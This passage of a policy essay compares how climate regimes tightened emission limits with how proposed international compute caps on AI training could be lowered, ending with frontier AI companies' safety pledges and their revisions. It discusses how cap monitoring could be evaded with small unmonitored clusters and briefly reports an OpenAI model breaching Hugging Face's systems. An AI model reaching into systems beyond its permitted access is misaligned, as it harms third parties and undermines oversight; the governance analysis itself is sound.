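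The procedure can also loosen a rule. The latest adjustments, announced in the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (2018), again concerned HCFCs. They let developed countries use the small amounts still permitted in the 2020s for a few more purposes, such as maintaining old fire-protection equipment. The protocol does not forbid backsliding and relies on the expert assessments and the large majority required for adjustments to prevent it.

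### New chemicals need a new treaty text

An adjustment can change the limit only for a chemical the protocol already lists. To add a chemical, the parties must amend the protocol, and an amendment binds only the states that ratify it.

The most recent example is the Kigali Amendment, which covers hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs). HFCs replaced CFCs and HCFCs and do not harm the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. The parties adopted the amendment on 15 October 2016, and it entered into force on 1 January 2019 (Government of Canada, *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on substances that deplete the ozone layer*, 2019). China and India accepted it only in 2021, and the United States in 2022.

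The Kigali Amendment requires most developed countries to cut HFCs by 85 per cent by 2036, and gives developing countries until the mid-2040s to make cuts of 80 or 85 per cent. Each state had to consent individually to controlling HFCs, but now that the protocol lists them, the parties can tighten these schedules by adjustment without each state consenting again.

### How much the procedure explains

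The Montreal Protocol had several advantages that climate agreements lack. A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, made about a quarter. Governments could control production at a few factories, whereas carbon dioxide comes from nearly every part of an economy.

Substitutes also arrived quickly. DuPont announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs, and it could expect to profit from selling the replacements. The treaty was partly responsible for these substitutes. Good ones did not yet exist for every use in 1987, and companies had little reason to develop more expensive chemicals until they expected governments to restrict the cheap ones.

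The protocol also penalized countries that stayed out. Parties had to ban CFC imports from them starting in 1990, and later exports to them. The London meeting set up the Multilateral Fund, through which richer countries pay poorer countries' additional costs of switching to other chemicals. China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992, after the fund's creation.

The United States, the largest user of CFCs, had a strong interest in acting. Its government estimated that preventing cancers among Americans would be worth far more than giving up CFCs would cost, even if other countries did little. No large emitter of carbon dioxide has had such a clear economic case for cutting its emissions.

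The parties were probably willing to tighten mostly because of these conditions, not because of Article 2(9). The conditions were weaker for methyl bromide, an ozone-depleting pesticide whose alternatives American strawberry and tomato growers considered inferior. In 1997 the parties used the same procedure to set an end date of 2005 for developed countries, but the United States then obtained "critical use" exemptions for 2005 that covered more than a third of its earlier consumption. Kyoto's adjustment procedure, which no country used, also suggests that an easy way to tighten does little when governments do not want to.

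The procedure itself let governments that agreed to a stricter CFC limit apply it within months, and it gave all parties the same obligations. If limits could only have been tightened by amendment, some parties would have had the 1987 limits, others the London limits and others the Copenhagen limits, and companies in countries that were slow to ratify could have gained customers from the delay.

### The EU's annual reduction factor

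The EU Emissions Trading System covers power stations, factories, some shipping and flights within Europe, which together produce about 40 per cent of the EU's emissions. Companies must hand in one allowance for each tonne they emit, and they can buy and sell allowances. The cap is the total number of allowances issued for a year.

At first the system resembled pledge-and-review. Each government proposed its own national total, and the European Commission could reject it. For 2005–2007 governments issued more allowances than companies needed, and the price fell almost to zero. The EU replaced the national totals with a single cap from 2013, which falls by a formula:

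*This year's cap = last year's cap − (reduction factor × reference quantity)*

The reference quantity is the average number of allowances issued each year in 2008–2012. After Britain left the market, it was about 1,955 million for power stations and factories. The factor in 2022 was 2.2 per cent, and the previous year's cap had been 1,571.6 million allowances:

*1,571.6 million − (2.2% × 1,954.7 million) = 1,528.6 million*

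The cap therefore fell by 43 million allowances. The factor applies to a fixed quantity, not to the previous year's cap, so the cap falls by the same number of allowances each year and eventually reaches zero.

| Period | Reduction factor | Approximate yearly fall in the cap | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–2020 | 1.74% | 34 million | Past |
| 2021–2023 | 2.2% | 43 million | Past |
| 2024–2027 | 4.3% | 84 million | In force |
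| From 2028 | 4.4% | 86 million | In law |
| 2031–2035 | 3.7% | 72 million | Proposed |
| 2036–2040 | 1.7% | 33 million | Proposed |

*The yearly falls all use the reference quantity for 2022. The actual quantity was larger before Britain left and grew again when shipping joined in 2024.*

The cap falls without any government making a new pledge. If legislators did nothing, new allowances would run out in about 2039, according to ICAP, an international forum of governments that run carbon markets.

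But legislators, not the formula, increased the factor. The European Parliament's *EU Emissions Trading System and market stability reserve* (2026) explains that the EU changes the factor by ordinary legislation, in which the Parliament and the Council of member governments have equal standing. Legislators nearly doubled the factor in 2023 to help meet the EU's stricter 2030 target. They also made two one-off reductions in the cap, the first of 90 million allowances, according to Agence Europe.

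### Surplus allowances and the reserve

A falling cap has little effect while companies hold more allowances than they need. Industrial output dropped after the 2008 financial crisis, but the number of allowances did not. Companies also used many cheap credits from projects abroad. By 2013 the surplus was about 2.1 billion allowances, roughly a full year's cap. The price had fallen from nearly €30 to below €5, so companies had almost no reason to cut emissions even though the cap was declining on schedule.

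The EU first postponed the sale of 900 million allowances and then created the market stability reserve, which has operated since 2019. When the surplus is large, the reserve takes in 24 per cent of it each year, for example 360 million from a surplus of 1,500 million, by holding back allowances that governments would have auctioned. When the surplus falls below 400 million, the reserve releases 100 million.

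Since 2023 the EU has also cancelled any allowances in the reserve above a ceiling. By the end of 2024 it had cancelled 3.2 billion, according to a Commission statement carried by Emirates7. That is about as many as the 2021 and 2022 caps combined. Kyoto's surplus, by comparison, still existed during the talks on the Paris Agreement.

Dwyer (2026) reports in *What the EU's carbon market review means for climate action*, published by Carbon Brief, that the carbon price rose tenfold between 2017 and 2021 and passed €80 a tonne. The reserve probably caused part of the rise, since traders knew from 2018 that it would withdraw and later cancel allowances. The EU also raised its 2030 climate target in those years, which made traders expect a tighter cap.

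Emissions in the sectors covered by the EU carbon market have halved since 2005. Subsidies for renewable power and the recession account for some of this, but the evidence that the market reduced emissions is stronger than the evidence that any round of NDCs did. Dwyer cites a London School of Economics analysis which finds that the market contributed to a 41 per cent reduction in industrial emissions in 2021–23.

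### The 2026 review

The higher factor set in 2023 became much harder to defend when energy prices rose again. In March 2026 ten governments, including those of Italy, Hungary and Poland, called the carbon market an "existential risk" to important industries. Italy had already asked the EU to suspend it. Spain, the Netherlands and five other countries urged the Commission not to severely weaken it.

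The first change concerned the reserve. On 1 April the Commission proposed to stop cancelling allowances. The Parliament and the Council instead agreed on 20 October to keep cancellation but raise its threshold from 400 million to 700 million allowances, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens carbon market rules but keeps controversial invalidation tool* (2026). The Parliament approved the deal in November by 403 votes to 78, with 146 abstentions (Votemap's *A higher threshold for cancelling allowances in the ETS reserve*). The deal lets up to 300 million more allowances stay in the reserve, and these could later return to the market.

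The larger proposal followed on 17 July. The Commission wants to lower the reduction factor to 3.7 per cent from 2031 and to 1.7 per cent from 2036, about the pace of the 2010s. The system would then keep issuing new allowances into the 2040s. To allow more emissions, the European Commission (2026) would also add 250 million tonnes of permanent carbon removals to the system and consider international credits from 2036. The reserve would absorb 12 per cent of a large surplus each year instead of 24 per cent. Companies that invested in cutting emissions would receive some free allowances until 2038, four years longer than planned.

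The Commission argues that the current factor would not be realistic after 2030 and that the slower one still fits the EU's target of a 90 per cent cut by 2040. The environmental group WWF estimates that the proposals would allow 2 billion extra tonnes of carbon dioxide, while Michael Bloss, a Green member of the Parliament, puts the figure at 1.4 billion. The proposals could allow these extra emissions and still fit the target, because the carbon market covers less than half of the EU's emissions. The EU can still reach 90 per cent through deeper cuts in transport, buildings and farming, or by buying credits abroad.

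Most of the additional allowances would come late. Calculated on the 2022 reference quantity, a factor of 3.7 instead of 4.4 per cent would add only about 14 million allowances in 2031 and 200 million in total by 2035. The change would have little effect this decade, but a company deciding whether to rebuild a steelworks has to think about prices in the 2040s. *Out of balance*, an analysis by the German research institute Oeko-Institut, warns that a higher cap could weaken the price signal and lock in carbon-intensive equipment.

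Governments had prepared this retreat while negotiating the 2040 target. In a compromise text, the Council of the EU (2025) had already stated that the revised cap should allow a limited amount of emissions after 2039. The softer formula thus seems to have been one of the concessions made to get a stricter headline target.

Peter Liese, the German conservative who is the Parliament's lead negotiator, wants to loosen the cap before 2035 as well, according to Euractiv's *Un député européen souhaite faciliter la décarbonisation industrielle à court terme*. In November negotiators provisionally agreed to give energy-intensive industries about 121 million more free allowances in 2026–2030 under a separate measure (The Brussels Times' *EU strikes carbon deal giving energy-intensive sectors millions in free allowances* (2026)). A leaked compromise on the main proposal contained further concessions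 to industry, according to Euronews' *EU climate ambitions under threat as carbon market reform is softened* (2026).

The main proposal was still under negotiation in early December, so the factor of 4.4 per cent remained law. The formula has held up fairly well so far. Opponents failed to suspend the market, and even the Commission's weaker version lowers the cap every year. Under a system of repeated pledges, the same governments could have slowed down by pledging less. Here they needed a majority to make a change, and the Parliament and the Council rejected the complete halt to cancellations. But the formula did not stop a broad enough coalition from planning a slower decline only three years after legislators had agreed on a faster one.

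### A union with courts

The EU can use such a formula because its members have already given up powers that states usually keep. The Council can change the carbon market by a qualified majority, which normally requires 55 per cent of the governments, representing 65 per cent of the EU's population. A government that loses the vote still has to apply the law.

Poland opposed the market stability reserve and asked the EU's Court of Justice to annul it, arguing that a measure with such a large effect on a country's choice of energy sources required unanimity. The court dismissed the case in 2018, and Poland remained in the system.

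Accredited inspectors check each company's reported emissions. A company that fails to hand in enough allowances pays a fine of €100 a tonne, adjusted for inflation, and still owes the missing allowances. The Court of Justice can also fine a government that does not apply the rules.

A member state cannot leave the carbon market without leaving the EU and losing its place in the single market. Britain's power stations and factories left the system only because Britain left the EU. Poorer members have a further reason to stay, since they receive extra allowances to auction and money to modernise their energy systems.

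Rival states share no parliament or court and are unlikely to let a majority decide questions of national security. Under the Montreal Protocol, a majority can bind the minority without such institutions, but the parties had agreed on the goal and could replace the banned chemicals at modest cost, and states that stayed out faced trade restrictions. A state that lost an important vote could still have left on a year's notice.

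## How compute-cap proposals provide for tightening

A fixed emissions limit allows the same amount of pollution every year, but a fixed compute cap allows more capable models as researchers improve algorithmic efficiency, which is how much capability a training method yields per operation.

Effective compute is a measure of this loosening. It is the number of operations used, multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date. If efficiency grows *k*-fold each year, an unchanged cap allows:

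*Effective compute after t years = cap × kᵗ*

To hold effective compute steady, governments would have to divide the cap by *k* every year, which is a cut of 1 − 1/*k*. The table shows the results for a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP at three rates that researchers have estimated.

| Yearly efficiency gain (*k*) | Growth in effective compute over five years if the cap stays fixed | Time for effective compute to double | Yearly cut needed to hold it steady | Cap after five years of such cuts |
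|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 243 times | 7.6 months | 67% | 4.1 × 10²¹ FLOP |
| 6 | 7,776 times | 4.6 months | 83% | 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP |
| 60 | 778 million times | 2 months | 98% | 1.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP |

These cuts are far steeper than the nearly 6 per cent annual fall in world emissions that UNEP's benchmark requires. At *k* = 6, effective compute would grow sixfold between annual reviews.

A lower cap is also harder to enforce. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP. Inspectors would monitor every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip. Sixteen of these chips would need about two years to reach that limit, so unmonitored clusters pose little threat to the ban at first. But if governments cut the cap sixfold each year to keep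 up with progress, the same 16 chips could reach it in four months after the first cut and in 20 days after the second. Inspectors would then have to look for smaller clusters, and Scher and colleagues think that those of fewer than 100 chips may already be quite difficult to find.

### How fast efficiency grows

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates of *k*, the yearly gain from algorithmic progress, that range from 3 to 60. The lowest comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) estimates a gain of about sixfold a year. When compounded, the highest and lowest estimates differ by a factor of 20 after one year and 3.2 million after five.

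Public data on training compute are scarce, and Scher and colleagues found confident estimates for only some models. If outsiders overestimate the compute used to train newer models, they may attribute gains from better methods to extra compute and so underestimate *k*.

An average rate also does not show sudden jumps. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Scher and colleagues find such jumps especially worrying because governments might have little warning.

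Researchers estimate *k* by comparing how much compute two methods need to reach the same level of capability, so its value can change with the test of capability they use. They may also miss gains made after training, such as when a better prompt improves an old model's performance or a "reasoning" model does more by running for longer. Barnett treats longer running as a separate way for a training cap to lose its effect.

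Past rates may not hold under a treaty either. Governments might slow progress by restricting research, while AI systems that can do AI research might speed it up.

This uncertainty matters for any cap that falls by formula, as the EU's carbon cap does. If governments assumed that *k* was 3 and it was really 6, effective compute would still double every year, reaching 32 times its original level after five. If they made the opposite mistake, effective compute would fall to 1/32 of its original level over the same period, and the cap would prohibit far more than they intended.

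### Who may change the limit

Several proposed agreements include a compute threshold that governments or experts could revise. An early example is *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), drafted with Akash Wasil. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) recommends a "conditional" treaty, under which developers above a threshold would have to pass audits. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a "pause button", a set of controls on chips that would let governments stop large training runs.

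Scher and colleagues, like Barnett, work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They want to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, AI much smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until developers can do so safely. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is similar but has a larger council and a different voting rule.

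| Proposal | Thresholds, in training FLOP | Who may change them | Decision rule | How often | If no decision is reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti | Ban above 10²⁴; safeguards above 10²¹ | An agency that the parties have yet to create | – | Review at least once a year | – |
| Scholefield and colleagues | Audits above a threshold still to be chosen | National AI safety institutes | – | – | – |
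| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵, as an example | Regulators, with an expert panel | – | "Regularly" | – |
| Scher and colleagues | Ban above 10²⁴, or 10²³ for further training of existing models; approval needed above 10²² | A technical body, under a council of the US and China | Consensus; each member has a veto | At any time; general review every three years | The old threshold stands |
| Book website | Same bans; advance reporting above 10²² | A technical secretariat, under a council of 15 states | Consensus, or a majority vote after 24 hours | At any time | The council votes; without a majority, the old threshold stands |

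*A dash means that the proposal's provisions on thresholds leave the point open.*

Miotti's draft treaty would have its parties meet in Geneva every year to review the cap. The draft acknowledges that dangerous systems will need fewer computing resources over time, but it has no rule for lowering the cap in response. It gives the power to adjust the thresholds to a future agency, and the parties promise only to negotiate in good faith to create that agency. It is unclear whether, until the agency exists, the yearly conference could change the cap or only discuss it.

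Scher and colleagues proposed the same 10²⁴ FLOP cap two years after Miotti. After two more years of algorithmic progress, that cap allows nine times as much effective compute if *k*, the yearly factor of improvement, is 3, and 36 times as much if *k* is 6.

The two drafts also count operations differently. Miotti's definition covers 32-bit operations, but developers can also train models with less precise 16-bit or 8-bit numbers. Scher and colleagues convert operations to a 16-bit equivalent or count them as they are, whichever gives the higher total, so a developer gains nothing by switching to 8-bit numbers. A poor definition could loosen a cap without changing its stated limit, much as Brazil's revised baseline loosened its emissions target.

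#### The MIRI draft

Under the MIRI draft, a Coalition Technical Body proposes changes to the thresholds. Its head, the Director-General, can make a change immediately if waiting would pose a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. At *k* = 6, effective compute grows by about 16 per cent in 30 days, so the Director-General could keep pace with steady progress if the council agreed each time.

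The council starts with two members, the United States and China, and MIRI's *Summary* of the draft does not specify whether it would ever have more. If either government withholds its approval, an emergency change lapses and the old threshold returns. The rule for ordinary changes seems slightly easier to satisfy, because the technical body may make them subject to a veto. A change might then pass if a government stayed silent, though the draft is not entirely clear on this.

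Scher and colleagues defend the consensus rule as protection against short-term pressure to relax the thresholds. But the rule also lets one government block a cut as easily as an increase, and effective compute then keeps rising under the unchanged cap. The review conference every three years does not remove this veto, because only the council can adopt amendments. In three years, effective compute would grow 27-fold at *k* = 3 and 216-fold at *k* = 6.

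Neither government can lower the cap alone, but each can block individual training runs above 10²² FLOP, because these need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector. This offers some protection during a deadlock. A run of 10²² FLOP, which needs no approval, could match what 10²⁴ FLOP achieved at the start after about two and a half years at *k* = 6, or just over four years at *k* = 3.

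The technical body can also loosen the rules by authorising runs above the cap for activities that the Director-General considers safe, such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles. Any council member can veto such an exemption.

#### A majority vote

The draft on the book's website gives the Director-General the same 30-day power, but makes it easier to keep a change in force. Its council consists of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states. If they cannot reach consensus within 24 hours, a majority of those present and voting decides. Ten members make a quorum, so six members could lower the cap over the objections of the United States and China.

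Under this draft, a developer may go ahead with an individual training run it has reported if the agency neither responds within 30 days nor asks for more time. The MIRI draft does not allow a run to begin until the inspectors approve it.

#### Institutes and regulators

Scholefield and colleagues would let AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models, decide the threshold. They do not explain how institutes in different countries would settle a disagreement. China had no official national institute when they wrote, although researchers had identified five Chinese institutions that together did similar work. The threshold determines which models need an audit, so if it stayed the same, increasingly capable models could avoid one.

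In their review of other proposals, Scholefield and colleagues cite Heim and Koessler's suggestion that governments revise thresholds as often as every couple of months. At *k* = 6, effective compute grows by about 35 per cent in two months.

Al Ramiah and colleagues also want regulators to be able to act quickly. They point to the EU's AI Act, which lets the European Commission update a compute threshold without approval from the full Parliament. The EU threshold triggers extra duties for developers but does not ban training, so it is a better precedent for how quickly regulators could tighten a cap than for how politically difficult that would be.

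Under offline licensing, one of the pause button's technical controls, a chip could perform only a set number of operations before its owner needed a new licence. If the licensing authority did nothing, the chip would shut down or become very slow. However, the authority could renew licences automatically, and the limit would apply to each chip's operations rather than to the size of a training run.

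### What would count as evidence

A body that wants to lower the cap has to know what developers can now achieve below it. Under the MIRI draft, the technical body can test models from declared training runs to see what capabilities different amounts of compute produce. It would also look for new prompting methods that make older models more capable.

Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest a broad set of capability tests, which regulators could use to lower the threshold when a model matched an earlier level of performance with less compute. For example, if a score that once required 10²⁴ FLOP now required a quarter of that, a proportionate adjustment would cut the threshold by 75 per cent. Al Ramiah and colleagues do not specify which tests to use or how far the threshold should fall, and they want a large safety margin because such tests are still imprecise.

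They do not want to use the tests as the main limit, since no set of tests can cover every danger. Scher and colleagues would also prefer to limit capabilities directly, but nobody can confidently predict, before training a model, what it will be able to do.

The tests also reveal progress only after someone has trained a more efficient model, when it may be too late to lower the cap. Barnett points out that a model might need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, and that governments could not reliably verify that a developer had deleted every copy. If the model was already dangerous, they would have to control its use as well as further training.

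Scher and colleagues therefore set the cap below the compute used for some models that already existed. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times the proposed cap. Developers could train an equally capable model under the cap after one year at *k* = 3, or after about seven months at *k* = 6.

### Restricting research to slow the loosening

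Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could keep lowering the cap indefinitely. If efficiency kept improving, consumer computers would eventually be able to train dangerous models, and they think monitoring everyone's computer would be wrong and might be impossible. They therefore also want to restrict the research that raises *k*.

The restrictions would cover methods that greatly increase the capabilities of general-purpose AI or greatly reduce the compute needed to train it. They would also cover ways to spread training across unmonitored sites and work on better AI chips. The technical body would class each type of restricted research as either prohibited or controlled, meaning that researchers could continue it under monitoring. Governments could not fund, publish or teach prohibited research. Most work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal.

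The technical body would also keep a list of approved training techniques. Developers could use only these techniques in runs above 10²² FLOP, so a new method would not immediately make large runs more efficient. Developers could still use the new method in smaller runs that inspectors do not see.

The restrictions would have to stop most progress to make a fixed cap nearly stable. If they reduced *k* from 6 to 3, effective compute would still grow 243-fold in five years. If they reduced *k* to 1.2, effective compute would grow about 2.5-fold over the same period, and governments could hold it steady by cutting the cap by 17 per cent a year.

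A limit on training might by itself slow research if researchers need large runs to test new methods. But they could still run many experiments below the cap.

Scher and colleagues concede that banning research is controversial and normally a bad idea. They argue that enforcement is possible because few people can do this work: about 5,000 researchers at the leading AI companies, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Inspectors could interview them, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Governments have restricted research before, as when the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about making nuclear weapons secret by default.

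Small projects would be much harder to detect. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a few researchers with ordinary hardware could develop an alternative to current methods. Barnett adds that researchers could move to states that refuse to cooperate, and that governments might not let inspectors into classified programmes.

The boundary between permitted and restricted research would also need regular revision. The MIRI draft uses the same procedure for this as for the cap, so a disagreement between the United States and China could prevent both a lower cap and a wider research ban.

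Barnett still thinks that governments would need some restrictions on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. The restrictions would become far less effective if AI systems could do the research themselves. Inspectors tracking a few thousand experts would then also have to monitor what existing models are doing, including those that developers trained legally before the agreement.

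## What the climate record implies for a renegotiated compute cap

No government has yet had to renegotiate a compute cap, so any lesson from climate policy is an inference. The comparison is still useful because governments have tried to lower agreed limits under at least five sets of rules, with very different results.

| System | Who sets the number | How often | What applies if talks fail | What leaving costs | Did limits tighten? |
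|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kyoto Protocol, second period | Governments negotiate, and each must accept its own target | Once, for 2013–2020 | No target once the period ends | A year's notice, no penalty | On paper, but for fewer countries, whose targets together exceeded their recent emissions |
| Copenhagen pledges | Each government | Once, with later requests to go further | The old pledge stands | Nothing | Hardly |
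| Paris Agreement | Each government | Every five years | The old NDC stands | A year's notice, no penalty | On paper, in about half of the 2020–22 updates; the 2035 round added little |
| Montreal Protocol | All parties, by consensus or a double-majority vote | Seven times between 1990 and 2018 | The existing schedule continues | A year's notice, then trade bans | Yes, from halving CFCs to ending them |
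| EU carbon market | A formula in EU law | Every year | The cap keeps falling | Leaving the EU and its single market | Yes, though the fall may slow after 2030 |

Limits tightened most in the Montreal Protocol and the EU carbon market. In both, a government could not keep a loose limit by refusing a new one, and leaving was expensive. Two cases cannot prove that these rules caused the tightening, especially since CFC makers had substitutes to sell and the EU has courts to enforce its limits. But under Kyoto, Copenhagen and Paris, where each government had to agree to its own target, renegotiation seems to have added little to the total effort required.

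### Where compute is the harder case

Technical progress has opposite effects on climate targets and compute caps. Cheaper solar panels and batteries can bring emissions below a target that nobody has updated, while better training methods let developers build more dangerous models under an old cap.

Even the Montreal procedure would be too slow to keep up with gains in algorithmic efficiency. An adjustment like London's would take at least 14 months from proposal to entry into force. In that time, effective compute under a fixed cap would grow 3.6-fold if efficiency tripled every year, and eightfold if it rose sixfold every year.

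Military rivalry makes each cut riskier for the state that accepts it. Ana Palacio, a former Spanish foreign minister, writes in *AI needs its own Paris Agreement* (Pearls and Irritations) that the United States and China each believe falling behind in AI would leave them vulnerable. *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* (Harvard International Review) suggests that both may be less willing to regulate themselves on AI than on climate.

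An equal cap would not give the two sides equal capability. The side with better training methods could build a stronger model under the same limit. The other side would then have a reason to resist further cuts, because extra compute is one way to catch up. If this inference is right, agreeing to tighten the cap could be harder than agreeing to the original one.

A single breach of a compute cap could also matter more than a single breach of a climate target. Emissions add up across countries, so one country's failure raises the total by a limited amount. The loss of the US targets, for example, raised projected warming by about 0.1°C. One training run above a compute cap could produce a dangerous model that other people then copy, even if every other state complies. Kyoto let a country that emitted too much buy units from one that had emitted less, but a state could not make up for an oversized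 training run by paying another state to train smaller models.

### Where compute is the easier case

A compute cap needs agreement from far fewer states than a climate treaty does. Perlo (2025) points out in *After Paris* that a few nations, mainly the United States and China, control the most advanced computing resources, and that climate policy has no direct parallel to this. The CFC industry is a closer match, since a handful of companies made most CFCs.

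This concentration weakens the main argument for self-set pledges. In Harstad's model, pledge-and-review achieves more than joint bargaining only because it attracts more countries. If only two states can train models near the cap, there is nobody else to attract. With the same illustrative weight of 0.1 for pledge-and-review, each country's extra cut would be ten times larger under joint bargaining between the two than under self-set pledges. Harstad did not apply the model to AI, and it leaves out military rivalry, so the result is only a rough guide.

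A compute cap is also easier to define than most climate targets. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP has no base year, so a government cannot loosen it by revising an old inventory, as Brazil did with its emissions target. Because few factories make advanced AI chips, governments could track supply at the source.

These advantages would shrink as the cap fell, because more companies and countries own enough chips for a smaller run. Operations are also only a proxy for what governments want to limit. How much an operation contributes to a model depends on the training method, whereas a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whatever its source.

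### The argument over a Paris Agreement for AI

Several writers want an AI agreement modelled on Paris, and the best argument for one is that more countries would join. Harvard International Review argues that Kyoto's negotiated targets probably discouraged large polluters such as the United States from taking part, while letting countries set their own targets helped bring more than 190 parties into Paris. *Towards a Global AI Governance Framework Through Lessons from the Paris Agreement* similarly argues that national interests and technical capacities differ too much for a binding global treaty.

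A Paris-style agreement could also get governments used to reporting. If states reported their chip stocks and largest training runs as they now report emissions, negotiators of a later cap would know much more about what they were limiting, even if the first pledges were weak.

A loose agreement would also leave room to learn. Villalobos and Maas's *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* examines a framework convention for AI, a treaty that starts with general duties and adds specific ones later through protocols. The 1992 climate convention worked this way. Governments that cannot yet agree on a safe amount of compute could start with definitions and reporting.

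Perlo wants negotiators to start drafting enforceable AI agreements before scientists agree on the risks. Governments took two decades of climate conferences to reach an agreement with non-binding emissions targets, which they knew at the time was not enough, and AI is moving much faster. Perlo also says that many countries missed their Kyoto targets, but all 36 that took part throughout complied. Kyoto's problems were loose targets and missing countries, and a binding AI treaty could have both.

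Harvard International Review adds that self-set targets let governments promise little and rely on others. They may also hesitate to criticise a weak performer if doing so would draw attention to their own failures.

Supporters concede much of this. Palacio wants verification borrowed from nuclear non-proliferation, and political bodies that can impose consequences on states that ignore their commitments. *Towards a Global AI Governance Framework* accepts that complete freedom to set goals does not produce results. Villalobos and Maas warn that a framework convention could be ineffective without strong obligations on some issues. None of them claims that self-set numbers and periodic review are enough. The parts of the Paris model they most want to keep, broad membership and regular reporting, would not lower a cap.

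People also disagree about how to read China's record. According to *Notes from the other existential risk*, many climate campaigners saw China as an obstacle after it refused binding targets and contributed to the collapse of the Copenhagen talks. China now makes over 80 per cent of the world's solar panels and installs more renewable capacity than all other countries combined. This is a good reason not to assume that China will always reject limits on AI. But clean energy gave China a large export industry, whereas a compute cap would restrain an industry it wants to build.

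### The Seoul commitments

AI companies already have a pledge system, but it covers dangerous capabilities rather than compute. In the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), 16 companies agreed to set thresholds above which a model's risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. Each also agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in February 2025. Companies may change their approach if they explain why, and nothing requires a new version to be as strict as the last.

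Four more companies joined later, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR's list of companies that have published such policies, names 12 of the 20 signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. IBM only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covers AI that runs on devices. The other six, 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI, had published nothing.

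Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no framework in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Two other large Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Alibaba, never signed.

Some companies were already doing most of what they pledged, as the EU was when it set its second Kyoto target. Anthropic had published its framework in September 2023, and it says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar ones within a few months (Anthropic, 2026).

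#### Revisions in both directions

OpenAI loosened its framework in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would now consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium risk".

Meta's revision tightened some terms and loosened another. In an earlier version, Meta defined its thresholds by whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, and promised to stop developing a model at the critical threshold if it could not reduce the risk. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the second version, applies to models that would "substantially contribute" to such a scenario, which should cover more models. It also adds loss of control as a risk. But the corresponding sentence no longer includes the promise to stop development and refers only to a list of measures.

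The most discussed change came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The company kept its existing safeguards and promised risk reports every three to six months. It had previously planned for strong future safeguards, which it could lower if competitors did not match them. Now it plans for weaker ones and will go further if others do or if it has a clear lead. Players in the ratchet experiments started low for a similar reason.

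Anthropic explained that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had acted slowly, and that one company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, since declaring it could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. They prefer an honest, weaker promise to one the company would not keep, but they worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse.

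The Future of Life Institute concludes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally. The institute is not neutral, since it campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, but the wording of Anthropic's and Meta's revisions supports its conclusion. The institute also reports that Anthropic and OpenAI now endorse the option of a pause only if companies in several countries, including the United States and China, pause together under verifiable terms. These offers resemble the conditional pledges that countries made at Copenhagen.

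#### A pledge that came into effect

OpenAI did slow down when it approached its own threshold. In August 2026, it said that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. The company's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) required it to halt further development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that this was the first time the company had paused any development over safety.

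The threshold was one cause. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also cites an incident in which another OpenAI model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI began rewriting its framework at the same time, though it described the changes as a tightening. Anthropic had also restructured its policy before reaching its higher thresholds. Companies seem most likely to change the limits they set for themselves when those limits start to constrain them.

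More frequent revision would not solve this. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy between September 2023 and July 2026. The company revised its policy much more often than countries revise their NDCs, and it used the revisions to loosen the policy as well as to tighten it.

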